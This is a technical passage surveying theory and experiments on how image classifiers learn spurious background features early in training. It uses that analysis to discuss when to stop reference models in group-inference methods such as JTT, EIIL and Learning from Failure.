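Theorem 4.3 describes a later point, after a number of steps proportional to (d log d)/η. By then the approximate linear model has reached its best fit, and the network is about to start learning nonlinear functions. What matters at this stage is each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, R = σ/‖v‖, where σ measures how much the noise varies along the feature. For an example in a majority group, the core feature's contribution is at most about

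$$|f(v_c)| \le \sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}$$

where R_s and R_c are the ratios for the spurious and core features.

The proof compares the best linear model with one that uses only backgrounds.

1. With two majority groups, a model that uses only the spurious features fits every majority example except for noise, and its loss is at most R_s². The best model's loss cannot be higher.
2. Using the core feature brings in the noise along that feature, which adds R_c²·f(v_c)²/2 to the loss.
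3. This added loss cannot exceed R_s², and rearranging gives the bound.

If the background's noise-to-signal ratio is a tenth of the bird's, the bird contributes at most 0.14 to an output whose target is 1. If the ratios are equal, the bound rises to 1.41, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem also requires balanced classes and a minority whose share of the data shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, so it does not cover a minority that stays at 5%.

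Both theorems also assume that the number of training examples and the number of hidden units are each larger than d^{1+δ}. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so the condition fails if the inputs are pixels. The theorems further assume that any two inputs are nearly at right angles, even if they share a background. The shared features can therefore make up only a small part of each input, which is a poor description of photographs that are mostly sea or forest.

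The hidden units start in matched pairs that cancel, so the untrained network outputs exactly zero. An ordinary random start could hide the tiny contributions in the first phase. Yang and colleagues also assume that the linear approximation still holds when the network receives a core or spurious feature by itself. They checked this assumption only on Colored MNIST, but Corollary 4.2 does not depend on it.

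### A theorem for very wide networks

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) obtain a result about a model's predictions on minority examples. They use the neural tangent kernel regime, the limit in which a network is so wide that training barely changes any single weight. In this limit, a fixed function, the kernel K(x, x'), describes how much a gradient step on example x' changes the output for example x.

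Let y be the label and a the spurious attribute, each either +1 or −1, and let α be the share of training examples in which they agree. Fazla and Hashemi assume a kernel of the form

$$K(x_j, x_i) = \beta^c\,y_j y_i + \beta^s\,a_j a_i$$

where β^c and β^s are the strengths of the core and spurious features. At the start of training, the core part of the network moves towards the correct label at a rate of β^c/2. The spurious part moves towards the label that usually goes with the attribute, at a rate of β^s(2α − 1)/2. The factor 2α − 1 arises because a share α of the examples push this part in one direction and the remaining 1 − α push it back.

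On a minority example the two parts conflict, so the output moves towards the wrong label if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$$

Under this condition, the expected output is right for every majority example and wrong for every minority example during some period at the start of training (Theorem 1), which is the pattern error splitting needs. The log loss at the expected output is then below log 2, the loss of an even guess, for majority examples and above it for minority examples.

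On Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the background needs to be 1.11 times as strong as the bird. Theorem 4.1 gives the same threshold when the classes have equal weight, but here it applies to both minority groups even though most of the images show landbirds. Yang and colleagues model land and water as unrelated features, so a network learns about water only from images of water, whereas Fazla and Hashemi model them as opposite values of one feature, so the network learns about both from every image. If the backgrounds were twice as strong as the birds, landbirds on water would be in the error set under the kernel model but not under the other model.

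A second version of the model gives each example its own feature strengths. The loss on a minority example then rises at the start of training only if its background feature is strong enough relative to its bird feature. A waterbird in front of a faint or ambiguous patch of land could therefore stay out of the error set, even if the network misclassifies most other waterbirds on land.

The proof uses only the direction in which the outputs first move. It shows that the period exists but gives no minimum length, and the result applies only to an average over random starting weights. The proof also assumes that separate parts of the network handle the core and spurious features.

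### Features that differ in complexity

Complexity doesn't matter in the models so far, because a linear model can use either feature. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) varies the complexity of features using Boolean functions, whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. A parity function of degree k multiplies k of the entries together. Knowing any k − 1 of them doesn't help predict the product, so the difficulty of learning a parity grows exponentially with its degree. A staircase function is the sign of the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + ⋯. A network can learn the short terms first and build on them, so the difficulty of learning a staircase grows only polynomially.

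In their datasets, the core feature is a function of one set of entries and always gives the correct label. The spurious feature is a function of other entries and agrees with the label for a share α of the examples. When both are parities, of degree c for the core feature and s for the spurious one, the initial gradients on their entries differ by a factor of roughly

$$(2\alpha-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}$$

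where n is now the length of the string. Qiu and colleagues used degrees of 4 and 10 in one experiment, with 90% agreement. For strings of 100 entries, the spurious feature's gradient would be larger by a factor on the order of a million. A difference in complexity can therefore produce a much clearer order of learning than a modest difference in signal strength.

The factor 2α − 1 appears here, in the kernel theorem and, when the classes are balanced, in Theorem 4.1. It is at most 1, the corresponding factor for a core feature that is always right. In all three models, the spurious feature must therefore be stronger or simpler than the core feature to be learned first.

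Label noise changes this in the pooled Colored MNIST data, where shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%. The same counting argument gives factors of 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour, so the model would learn colour first even if the two signals were equally strong. This is one reason success on Colored MNIST is weak evidence that a method will work on datasets with accurate labels.

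Learning the spurious feature first also slows the learning of the core feature. Suppose part of the network already predicts from the spurious feature with confidence α. With log loss, the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the logit is proportional in size to the probability the network gives the wrong label.

1. A share α of the examples are majority examples, each with a pull of 1 − α.
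2. The remaining share of 1 − α are minority examples, each with a pull of α.
3. The average pull is 2α(1 − α). For an untrained network, which gives each label a probability of one half, it is 1/2.

The gradient on the core feature is therefore 4α(1 − α) times what it would be without the spurious correlation. This factor is 0.36 at 90% agreement, 0.19 at 95% and 0.04 at 99%. Qiu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained networks with 100 hidden units on an unlimited supply of new examples. The time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until agreement reached a threshold, then rose sharply. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The networks eventually learned the core feature even at 99% agreement.

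They also found that the hidden units divided into two subnetworks. Some units had large weights on the spurious entries and kept them throughout training, while others gradually developed large weights on the core entries. This gives some support to Fazla and Hashemi's assumption of separate parts. But the division may not always be stable. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) examined a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST with a high learning rate. Units that mainly represented the class tended to keep doing so until the end of training, but units that mainly represented the colour did not.

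For parities, Qiu and colleagues proved results about separate stages of training, with assumptions about the network's state at the start of each. With staircase functions, the network learned both features over the same period, so a network does not always learn a spurious feature in a distinct early phase, even when that feature is simpler.

### A proof for the whole course of training

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows one such problem from random initialization to the end of training. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is +1 when the first two entries of the input differ. This product is the core feature, and a linear model cannot use it because neither entry is informative alone. The third entry is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The remaining entries are noise. Both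 layers of the network train together on new batches of data, and the proof does not replace the network with a linear model.

Training has two main phases. In the first, the weights on both features grow by a similar percentage per step, but each step also adds a constant amount that is about √d times larger for the spurious weights, where d is the number of entries. By the end of this phase, the network predicts x₃ on nearly every input, so its errors are almost exactly the minority examples, as error splitting requires. This part of the proof holds for any fixed α above one half.

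In the second phase, the network is already confident about the majority examples, so they produce little gradient and the core weights almost stop growing. If the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This remains true after the network has trained on as many examples as it would need to learn the core feature without x₃.

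With a fixed minority share, the spurious weights eventually overshoot and shrink, which gives the core feature a chance to grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this in simulations with 100 entries and a sufficiently large minority, where several units began to learn the core feature at around step 500. In a simplified model of a single unit, they derived the rate at which the core weights then grow:

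$$R = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The rate is 0.28 when 95% of the examples are in the majority group and 0.09 when 99% are. In this model, the network therefore depends on the spurious feature for longer when the minority group is smaller.

### What the idealised models leave out

The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, while image classifiers have dozens. Depth probably strengthens the effect. Hermann and colleagues found that trained linear models had little bias towards the more available feature, a single nonlinear hidden layer produced a bias, and deeper networks had a stronger one. This is compatible with the nearly linear phase that Yang and colleagues describe, because a linear model also learns strong features first but can correct the imbalance if it trains for long enough.

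The optimiser also affects which features a network learns. The theorems concern plain gradient descent, but many practitioners use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On the kind of staircase data that Qiu and colleagues designed, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam learned the core feature better and retained less of the spurious one than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. Training the reference model with Adam might therefore weaken the bias that error splitting relies on.

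Real images also contain more than one core and one spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar list this among the limits of their analysis. A bird has a shape, a colour and a texture, and some of these may be as simple as the background. A network could learn these easier parts of the core feature early in training, along with the spurious one.

The largest omission is pretraining. These theorems all assume that training starts from random weights, but the usual reference model for Waterbirds and CelebA is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, so the network can detect many features of birds before it sees any Waterbirds image. In the terms of Marty and colleagues, pretraining shortens the description of the bird rule. It may also make the core feature nearly linear in the network's final layers, which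 would remove much of the difference in complexity on which the Boolean results depend.

Pretraining could make the nearly linear analysis more applicable, because the condition on the amount of data is easier to meet for pretrained features than for pixels. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 values per image, fewer than the number of Waterbirds training images. But the strengths in Theorem 4.1 would then be those of bird and background in the pretrained features, and the theorem gives no way to predict those strengths.

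Pretraining also seems to affect how early the groups can be separated. With a pretrained ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues could separate them after one or two passes through the data. When they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a subset of ImageNet, they used the groups from the eighth pass, and they attribute the delay to the lack of pretraining. The datasets differed, so the comparison is rough. Whether a pretrained network still learns to use the background before the bird depends on how strongly its existing features represent each, and that can only be established by measuring real image classifiers.

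## Evidence that image classifiers use backgrounds early

A reference model's early mistakes will follow the background only if classifiers learn to use backgrounds, and do so before they learn to use the object. Most experiments on backgrounds examine fully trained models, so they test only whether classifiers use backgrounds.

### Removing and swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took images from nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. In one test set, they covered each object with copies of its surroundings. In a second, they pasted each object onto a background from the same class, and in a third, onto one from a random class. The second and third sets have the same cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a model depends on a matching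 background.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained either on all of ImageNet or on images of the nine classes only.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
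| Difference between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Random guessing would score 11%. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but the one trained on nine classes relies far more on the background. Xiao and colleagues found no evidence that ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images explain the difference. This matters for error splitting because the reference model usually starts from ImageNet weights, and so from a network that relies less on the background.

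Changing the training data can also remove a network's dependence on backgrounds. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on background-only images was about 15%, barely above chance. On objects with random backgrounds, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original images. An ordinary network, though, predicted the background's class for 87.5% of the objects when they were placed on at least one of the backgrounds tested.

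Classifiers show a similar weakness on natural photographs, but the cause is harder to isolate. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion), so the view at each site hardly changes. They trained a network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. Its error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones.

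Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.1% at familiar sites and 19.6% at new ones. This halved the gap from 22 points to 11, as one would expect if the network relied on backgrounds. But a gap remained even with most of the background gone, and the sites also differ in lighting and camera type, so the background probably explains only part of the original gap. Researchers still use these images to test how well models perform in new places, as in *WildIng* (2026).

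### Current models

Newer kinds of model also rely on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and filled the holes with generated scenery. Accuracy on objects against neutral backgrounds was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original images. When only the background remained, six representative models predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

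Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. Accuracy fell in all 35 models, by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar backgrounds. Natural scenery caused most of the decline, while some backgrounds, more often human settings, had the opposite effect.

How much a classifier relies on the background also varies by class. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compared versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. Classes that depended strongly on the background in one version usually did so in the others, but one class lost about 80% of its accuracy with one version and 20% with another. A reference model's errors may therefore depend on the background in some classes of a dataset and not in others.

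These results support the first claim fairly well, but they also show that finished models get most of their accuracy from the object. Error splitting requires a stage of training at which models get most of their accuracy from the background.

### Networks during training

Yang and colleagues tested whether LeNet-5, a small image network, relies on colour early in training. They used a version of Colored MNIST with five classes, in which 99.5% of each class's training digits had that class's own colour. Up to the second epoch (pass through the training set), the colour almost entirely determined the network's output. They report similar results on Waterbirds.

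Colored MNIST is an extreme case, because a network can read the colour directly from the pixels and only one digit in 200 has a colour that doesn't match its class. In the benchmark results that Yang and colleagues quote for it, fully trained ERM had an average test accuracy of 20.1%, about the same as guessing among five classes. This is better evidence that a network can use colour instead of shape than that it uses colour first and shape later.

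Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured how many layers a network needs to classify an image. At each layer, they found the 29 training images whose internal representations were most similar to the image's, and predicted its label from their labels. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes, so a low depth means the image is easy for the network.

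They first tested whether depth predicts which feature a network uses. Each image had two halves, either of which determined the label. The core half was an item of clothing, with an average depth of 3.9. When the spurious half was a handwritten digit (average depth 2.2), blanking it out reduced accuracy to 50.8%. When it was a photograph of a vehicle (average depth 6.8), accuracy was still 99.0% after they blanked it out. For another pair, with depths only about one layer apart, accuracy after blanking averaged 68.8% but varied greatly between runs. If two features are about equally easy, chance may decide which one the network uses.

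Murali and colleagues then tracked prediction depth during training. In one set of chest X-rays, the label was a collapsed lung and the spurious feature was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A group of images with low depth appeared in the first epoch and stayed about the same size, while the model learned only gradually to classify images that needed the later layers. Heat maps of the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. In all their experiments, the low-depth group was visible within two epochs.

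They also trained a ResNet-18 on photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. It reached 97.2% accuracy in training and 59.9% on test images with the pairing reversed. With balanced training data, the test accuracy was 80.2%, so the correlation lowered it by about 20 points. But a network that used only the background would have scored about 90% in training and at most about 10% on the reversed images, so this network had clearly learned a good deal about the animals by the end of training.

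The depth measurements are only indirect evidence about whether a classifier learns the background before the animal. A classifier might recognize a cow by a brown patch as easily as it recognizes grass by a green one, and either would give a low depth. Establishing the order requires scoring the animal and the background separately during training, which Murali and colleagues did not do.

### Separate scores for bird and background

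Qiu and colleagues did score the two features separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it after every 500 training images on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The core correlation C measures how well the model's predictions match the bird, and the spurious correlation S measures how well they match the background. Each is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for perfect disagreement.

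These two numbers determine the accuracy on majority and minority images. A correct prediction on a majority image matches both the bird and the background. On a minority image, it matches the bird and contradicts the background. Therefore

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} = \frac{1 + C + S}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} = \frac{1 + C - S}{2}$$

The network misclassifies most minority images exactly when S is greater than C. For example, if S is 0.6 and C is 0.3, it correctly classifies 95% of majority images and 35% of minority images. With the values swapped, it correctly classifies 65% of minority images, so an error set would leave out most of them. So a network can rely substantially on the background and still be a poor reference model.

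Qiu and colleagues count Waterbirds among the datasets where the network follows the spurious feature more closely than the core feature at some point in training. Their comparison of starting weights complicates this, because the network never learned the core feature on Waterbirds when it started from random weights, and it kept a low spurious correlation throughout training when it started from ImageNet weights.

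A network that starts from random weights may make the errors the method needs, but it never goes on to learn to recognize the bird. A second network with the same start might not either, even with better groups. A pretrained network can learn to recognize the bird, but S may exceed C only briefly, or only for some kinds of image.

### What pretraining already provides

A pretrained network may not need to learn either feature from Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, replaced only its last layer, and fitted that layer to held-out Waterbirds images balanced across the four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, although the other layers had never trained on Waterbirds. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. For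 a larger network with more pretraining, accuracy was 94.0% without training the other layers on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it.

The pretrained features also contain information about the background. When Izmailov and colleagues trained models on Waterbirds and then fitted the last layer to predict land or water instead, worst-group accuracy was about 91%. Training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to predict in the models they tested. Training on CelebA made gender harder to predict in many models.

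The ordinary ERM classifier nevertheless had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and refitting its last layer raised this to 91.1%. The classifier had already learned the bird features, but its last layer gave them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) likewise found that pretrained models use the background on data like Waterbirds, yet learn the bird features almost as well as models trained without the correlation between bird type and background.

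For a pretrained reference model, premise 1 is therefore mostly about which existing feature the network starts to use first. The bird and the background are about equally easy to decode, which gives no particular reason to expect a long stage in which the network uses only the background. But the network could still use the background first, because the order in the nearly linear models depends on signal strength, which is different from decoding accuracy.

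Yang and colleagues reported that the groups separated later without pretraining, at the eighth epoch instead of the second, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. They chose the Waterbirds epoch from the first two using group-labelled validation images. For the network trained from scratch on part of ImageNet, they examined only epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the groups may have first separated before the eighth.

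An epoch also involves much more training on the ImageNet subset than on Waterbirds. Two epochs on Waterbirds amount to 9,590 image presentations, or about 75 updates with a batch size of 128, while eight epochs on the ImageNet subset amount to about two million presentations.

### Could rare labels cause the same errors?

Early mistakes on waterbirds may have nothing to do with the background. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, so a network that had learned only which label is more common would predict "landbird" every time. Its error set would contain all 56 waterbirds on land and all 1,057 on water, but none of the 184 landbirds on water. Minority examples would make up 5% of the error set, the same as their share of the training set.

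Comparing groups within a class distinguishes errors caused by a rare label from errors caused by reliance on the background. Landbirds are the more common class, so rarity cannot explain why a network misclassifies them more often on water than on land. For waterbirds, rarity would cause errors on both backgrounds, whereas reliance on the background would cause errors mainly on land.

Having one label rarer than the other seems to matter little in models fully trained on Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 62.6% with ERM and 62.8% when they balanced the classes. This may not hold after one epoch, when a network could still be adjusting to how common each label is.

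CelebA is more concerning because only about one in seven training images shows a blond person. When Yang and colleagues compared the groups inferred by JTT and EIIL with the dataset's attributes, the groups matched hair colour more closely than gender. EIIL's reference model had trained for one epoch, so its early errors depended at least partly on the label, which is hair colour.

Qiu and colleagues gave the rarer class more weight when they trained on Waterbirds, so their curves largely avoid this problem. But JTT trains its reference model with plain ERM, which leaves the classes unbalanced, so their curves may not describe the errors that model would make.

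### A direct test

Waterbirds allows a direct test because researchers can paste any bird onto any background. They could show the network held-out birds, each on both land and water, every few updates from the start of training. If the network uses the background first, changing the background early in training should reverse its prediction, while changing the bird should not. Later, changing the bird should have the larger effect.

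For error splitting to work, the network would also have to misclassify, at some stage of training, both most landbirds on water and most waterbirds on land, while classifying most of each majority group correctly. An average over the two minority groups could hide a failure in one of them. The test should use the same starting weights, optimiser and class weighting as the reference model. It should also use several random seeds, since the order in which the network learns the features may vary between runs if they are about equally easy to learn.

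The experiment would also need a control network trained on the same birds with randomly assigned backgrounds. Some landbirds may be harder to see against water, and the control network would make more mistakes on those too. Only errors beyond the control network's level would be evidence that the network being tested had learned to associate water with waterbirds.

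## When to stop the reference model

Creager and colleagues stopped the Waterbirds reference model after one epoch of ERM. With this model, EIIL followed by GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for GroupDRO with human group labels. They found that EIIL performed worse with reference models trained for longer, but they give no figures for those runs, so it is unclear how quickly performance fell.

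Creager and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that the network relies mostly on backgrounds early in training, which makes its accuracy differ sharply between groups, and that EIIL infers environments from this difference. In their explanation, the difference shrinks as training continues, so EIIL has less information for inferring environments.

The first half of this hypothesis is uncertain. The reference model started from ImageNet weights, and Qiu and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 initialized the same way had a low spurious correlation throughout training on Waterbirds. The second half is easier to check, because we can calculate how the signal changes as the model makes fewer mistakes.

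### Why the signal fades

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tracked the training loss of majority and minority examples separately, using coloured digits and small photographs in which each class usually had its own type of image corruption. The majority loss fell quickly to almost zero. The minority loss first rose, and began to fall only once the majority loss was near zero. When the network instead had to predict the colour or the corruption, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

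The group sizes in Waterbirds may explain why the minority loss falls late. Suppose a model uses only the background and gives every prediction 95% confidence. Each example's pull under the log loss is again the probability the model gives the wrong label. The 4,555 majority examples therefore have a total pull of about 4,555 × 0.05 = 228, and the 240 minority examples have a total pull of about 240 × 0.95 = 228 in the opposite direction. The pulls cancel, so the model cannot lower its loss by becoming more or less confident in the background.

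Any further improvement has to come from information other than the background. The network can learn to recognise the birds, or it can memorise individual images by their incidental details. Both reduce mistakes on minority examples, so the error set shrinks even if the network is only memorising.

The effect on EIIL's search follows from its gradient objective, in which each mistake makes a positive contribution and each correct prediction a negative one. Let P be the total from the mistakes and N the size of the total from the correct predictions. The error split gives the objective a value of (P + N)/n, while two random halves give about |P − N|/n. The most that the search can gain over a random split is therefore

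$$\frac{(P+N)-|P-N|}{n} = \frac{2\min(P,N)}{n}$$

This value is 0.28 for the background-only model at 95% confidence. It falls to 0.08 if the network later makes only 71 mistakes at the same confidence, and to zero if it makes none. With no mistakes, all the contributions have the same sign and every assignment gives the objective the same value, so the search leaves the random starting assignment unchanged.

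A fully trained network can still be much more accurate on some groups than on others. After 300 epochs, Creager and colleagues' ERM model had 100% accuracy on the training set but 60.3% on the worst test group. The difference between groups had disappeared only on the training images, which is why Pezeshki and colleagues use predictions on held-out images instead.

### What a late error set leaves out

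An invented example using the 4,555 majority and 240 minority images of Waterbirds shows how stopping late changes the split. At the earlier stopping time, the network misclassifies 2% of majority examples and 90% of minority examples. At the later one, it misclassifies 0.5% and 20%. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to a minority group, and recall is the share of all minority examples that the error set contains.

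| | Earlier stop | Later stop |
|---|---|---|
| Majority examples in the error set | 91 | 23 |
| Minority examples in the error set | 216 | 48 |
| Minority examples outside it | 24 | 192 |
| Precision | 70% | 68% |
| Recall | 90% | 20% |

Stopping the reference model later sharply reduces recall but hardly changes precision. About two thirds of the misclassified images are minority examples at either stopping time, so someone who looked through them might conclude that the later split was just as good.

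Stopping later mostly harms the larger part of the split, the correctly classified images. Background and label agree for 99.5% of these images after the earlier stop but only 95.9% after the later one. That is close to the 95.0% in the whole training set, so this part has almost the same problem as the original data. GroupDRO can achieve a low average loss on it while failing on most of its 192 minority examples, and JTT gives those examples no extra weight.

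The error set shrinks from 307 to 71 examples, which one can observe without group labels. But nobody can tell which size is right without knowing how many minority examples there are.

A theorem in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes the composition of the error set under an idealised form of simplicity bias. The model predicts the spurious attribute except with probability ε, so it misclassifies a share ε of majority examples and 1 − ε of minority examples. If minority examples make up a share π of the data, Bayes' theorem gives

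$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\pi}{(1-\epsilon)\,\pi + \epsilon\,(1-\pi)}$$

With π at 5%, the error set is 72% minority when ε is 2% and 50% minority when ε is 5%. The theorem cannot describe the later stop in the table because ε sets both error rates, so a model that gets more minority examples right must get more majority examples wrong. In real training both error rates usually fall together, so the theorem applies to a particular moment and does not specify when it occurs.

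### One epoch or sixty

JTT seems to need a much later stopping time than the one epoch Creager and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues tried training the reference model on Waterbirds for 20 to 100 epochs and settled on 60. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high when the reference model had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and lower when it had trained for much less or much more.

Most of this difference comes from the training settings. For their ERM baseline, Liu and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty of strength 0.0001 on large parameter values. For JTT, they chose a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty strength of 1. Each step of the JTT reference model was therefore about a hundredth as large for the same gradient, and the penalty was 10,000 times as strong.

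Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough comparison of the two stopping times. With batches of 64 images, an epoch of Waterbirds takes 75 updates, so JTT's 40 to 60 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001 total 0.030 to 0.045. Creager and colleagues took their ERM settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who used batches of 128. If their reference model also had a learning rate of 0.001, its single epoch of 38 updates totals 0.038, which is within the range for JTT.

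The match is only rough, because gradients change in size during training and the strong penalty limits how closely the JTT model can fit the data at any point. But the calculation shows that one epoch in one paper can correspond to dozens in another.

Dataset size also matters. Liu and colleagues trained for one epoch on CelebA and two on each of the language datasets, and they attribute the longer training on Waterbirds to its small training set. Sixty epochs on Waterbirds amount to 287,700 image presentations, less than twice the 162,770 in one epoch on CelebA.

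"Early" is therefore better understood as how little the model has fitted than as how many epochs it has trained. On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for 1,000 steps, as long as the final model. Their ERM model had a training accuracy of only 86.3%, close to the 85% that colour alone would give, so it had fitted very few of the digits whose colour was misleading. A long run can produce a useful error set if the network has not yet fitted such exceptions.

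Training can also stop too soon, while the model's mistakes are still mostly arbitrary. This would explain the lower accuracy Liu and colleagues found at the short end of their range.

### How much the timing matters

Pezeshki and colleagues plotted the worst-group accuracy of earlier environment-inference methods on Waterbirds against the stopping time. Accuracy was 79% at the best stopping time and 68% without early stopping. In the same comparison, ERM reached 61% and GroupDRO with human group labels reached 87%. The best stopping time recovered 18 of the 26 points between ERM and GroupDRO, and training without early stopping recovered seven. The 79% is the highest point on the curve, so it's an optimistic estimate of the accuracy with a stopping time chosen in advance.

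In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues kept updating the error set. They first trained a reference model for 50 epochs, as usual. While the final model trained, they replaced the error set with that model's mistakes every K epochs.

| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% |
| 50 | 88.6% |

Standard JTT, which never updates the error set, reached 86.7%. Frequent updates clearly hurt performance, even though Liu and colleagues retuned the settings for each interval. This is probably because the final model trains with extra weight on the original error set and soon fits those examples. Its new mistakes are then less likely to come from the minority groups, so updating the set shifts the extra weight to other examples.

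Neither experiment measures how much the reference model relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues controlled this directly in an artificial regression problem, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The target y is a core feature v plus noise, and the spurious feature z is y plus less noise. Because z follows y closely, ERM gives z a lot of weight. The correct solution gives weight 1 to v and weight 0 to z.

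In one experiment, the reference models mixed a predictor that used only the core feature, v, with one that used only the spurious feature, z. The mixture was set by α, which ranged from 0 (v alone) to 1 (z alone), and EIIL found useful environments only when α was high. With an ordinary ERM reference model, EIIL's squared error in the weight on v was 0.15, compared with 0.67 for IRM with hand-designed environments and 0.83 for ERM itself.

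This is the clearest evidence that the reference model must rely mainly on the spurious feature. It supports the hypothesis about Waterbirds only indirectly, since nobody measured α while training a network. The requirement also isn't absolute, because EIIL improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a reference model that probably used both bird and background.

In a second controlled test, Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. When they flipped more than 20%, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and IRM with EIIL's environments matched or exceeded IRM with the supplied ones. When they flipped fewer than 10%, ERM learned shape and EIIL failed. When they replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only colour, EIIL worked well at every level of label noise, so the failure came from the reference model. They do not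 report whether stopping that model earlier would have helped.

### Limiting the reference model in other ways

Early stopping is one of several ways to keep a network from fitting the exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues classify earlier methods by how they limit the reference model. The "too-good-to-be-true prior" uses a network with few parameters, and Correct-n-Contrast uses strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights at each step.

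Using a small network or strong weight decay for the reference model assumes that the core feature takes more capacity to learn than the spurious one. The CelebA results of Sagawa and colleagues give this some support, because strong weight decay made ERM slightly less accurate on the worst group. But a small network can also learn a simple part of the core feature, such as a bird's colour. Choosing the network's size or the strength of the decay can also be as hard as choosing a stopping time.

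Nam and colleagues change the loss function instead. Their method, Learning from Failure, trains the reference model with generalised cross-entropy:

$$\text{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary log loss, also called cross-entropy (CE). The gradient is

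$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor p_y^q is close to 1 for an example the model confidently gets right, and close to 0 for one it gets badly wrong. With q = 0.7 and a background-only model at 95% confidence, the factor is 0.96 for a majority example and 0.12 for a minority one. Under the log loss, the majority and minority groups each had a total pull of 228. The factor reduces these totals to 220 and 28, so the model becomes still more confident in the background.

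The new balance point is far more extreme. A background-only model stops changing its confidence p when

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1-q} = \frac{4{,}555}{240}$$

With the log loss (q = 0), this gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the label that usually goes with the background. With q = 0.7, the odds are about 18,000 to 1. At these balance points, each minority example has a pull of 0.95 with the log loss but only about 0.001 with q = 0.7. Such a weak pull does very little to make the network memorise the minority examples, so it can train for much longer before they leave the error set.

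In Learning from Failure, the two models train together, and each example's weight in the second model's loss is

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \text{CE}(f_D(x), y)}$$

where f_B is the reference model and f_D is the second model. An example that only the reference model finds difficult gets a weight near 1. This uses the sizes of the losses, so it does not need a strict division into correct and incorrect predictions.

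Nam and colleagues tested what the special loss contributed by replacing it with the log loss and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. They used datasets in which 99% of the training examples were majority examples, and whose test sets had no correlation between the two attributes.

| Dataset | ERM | Reference model with log loss | Reference model with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
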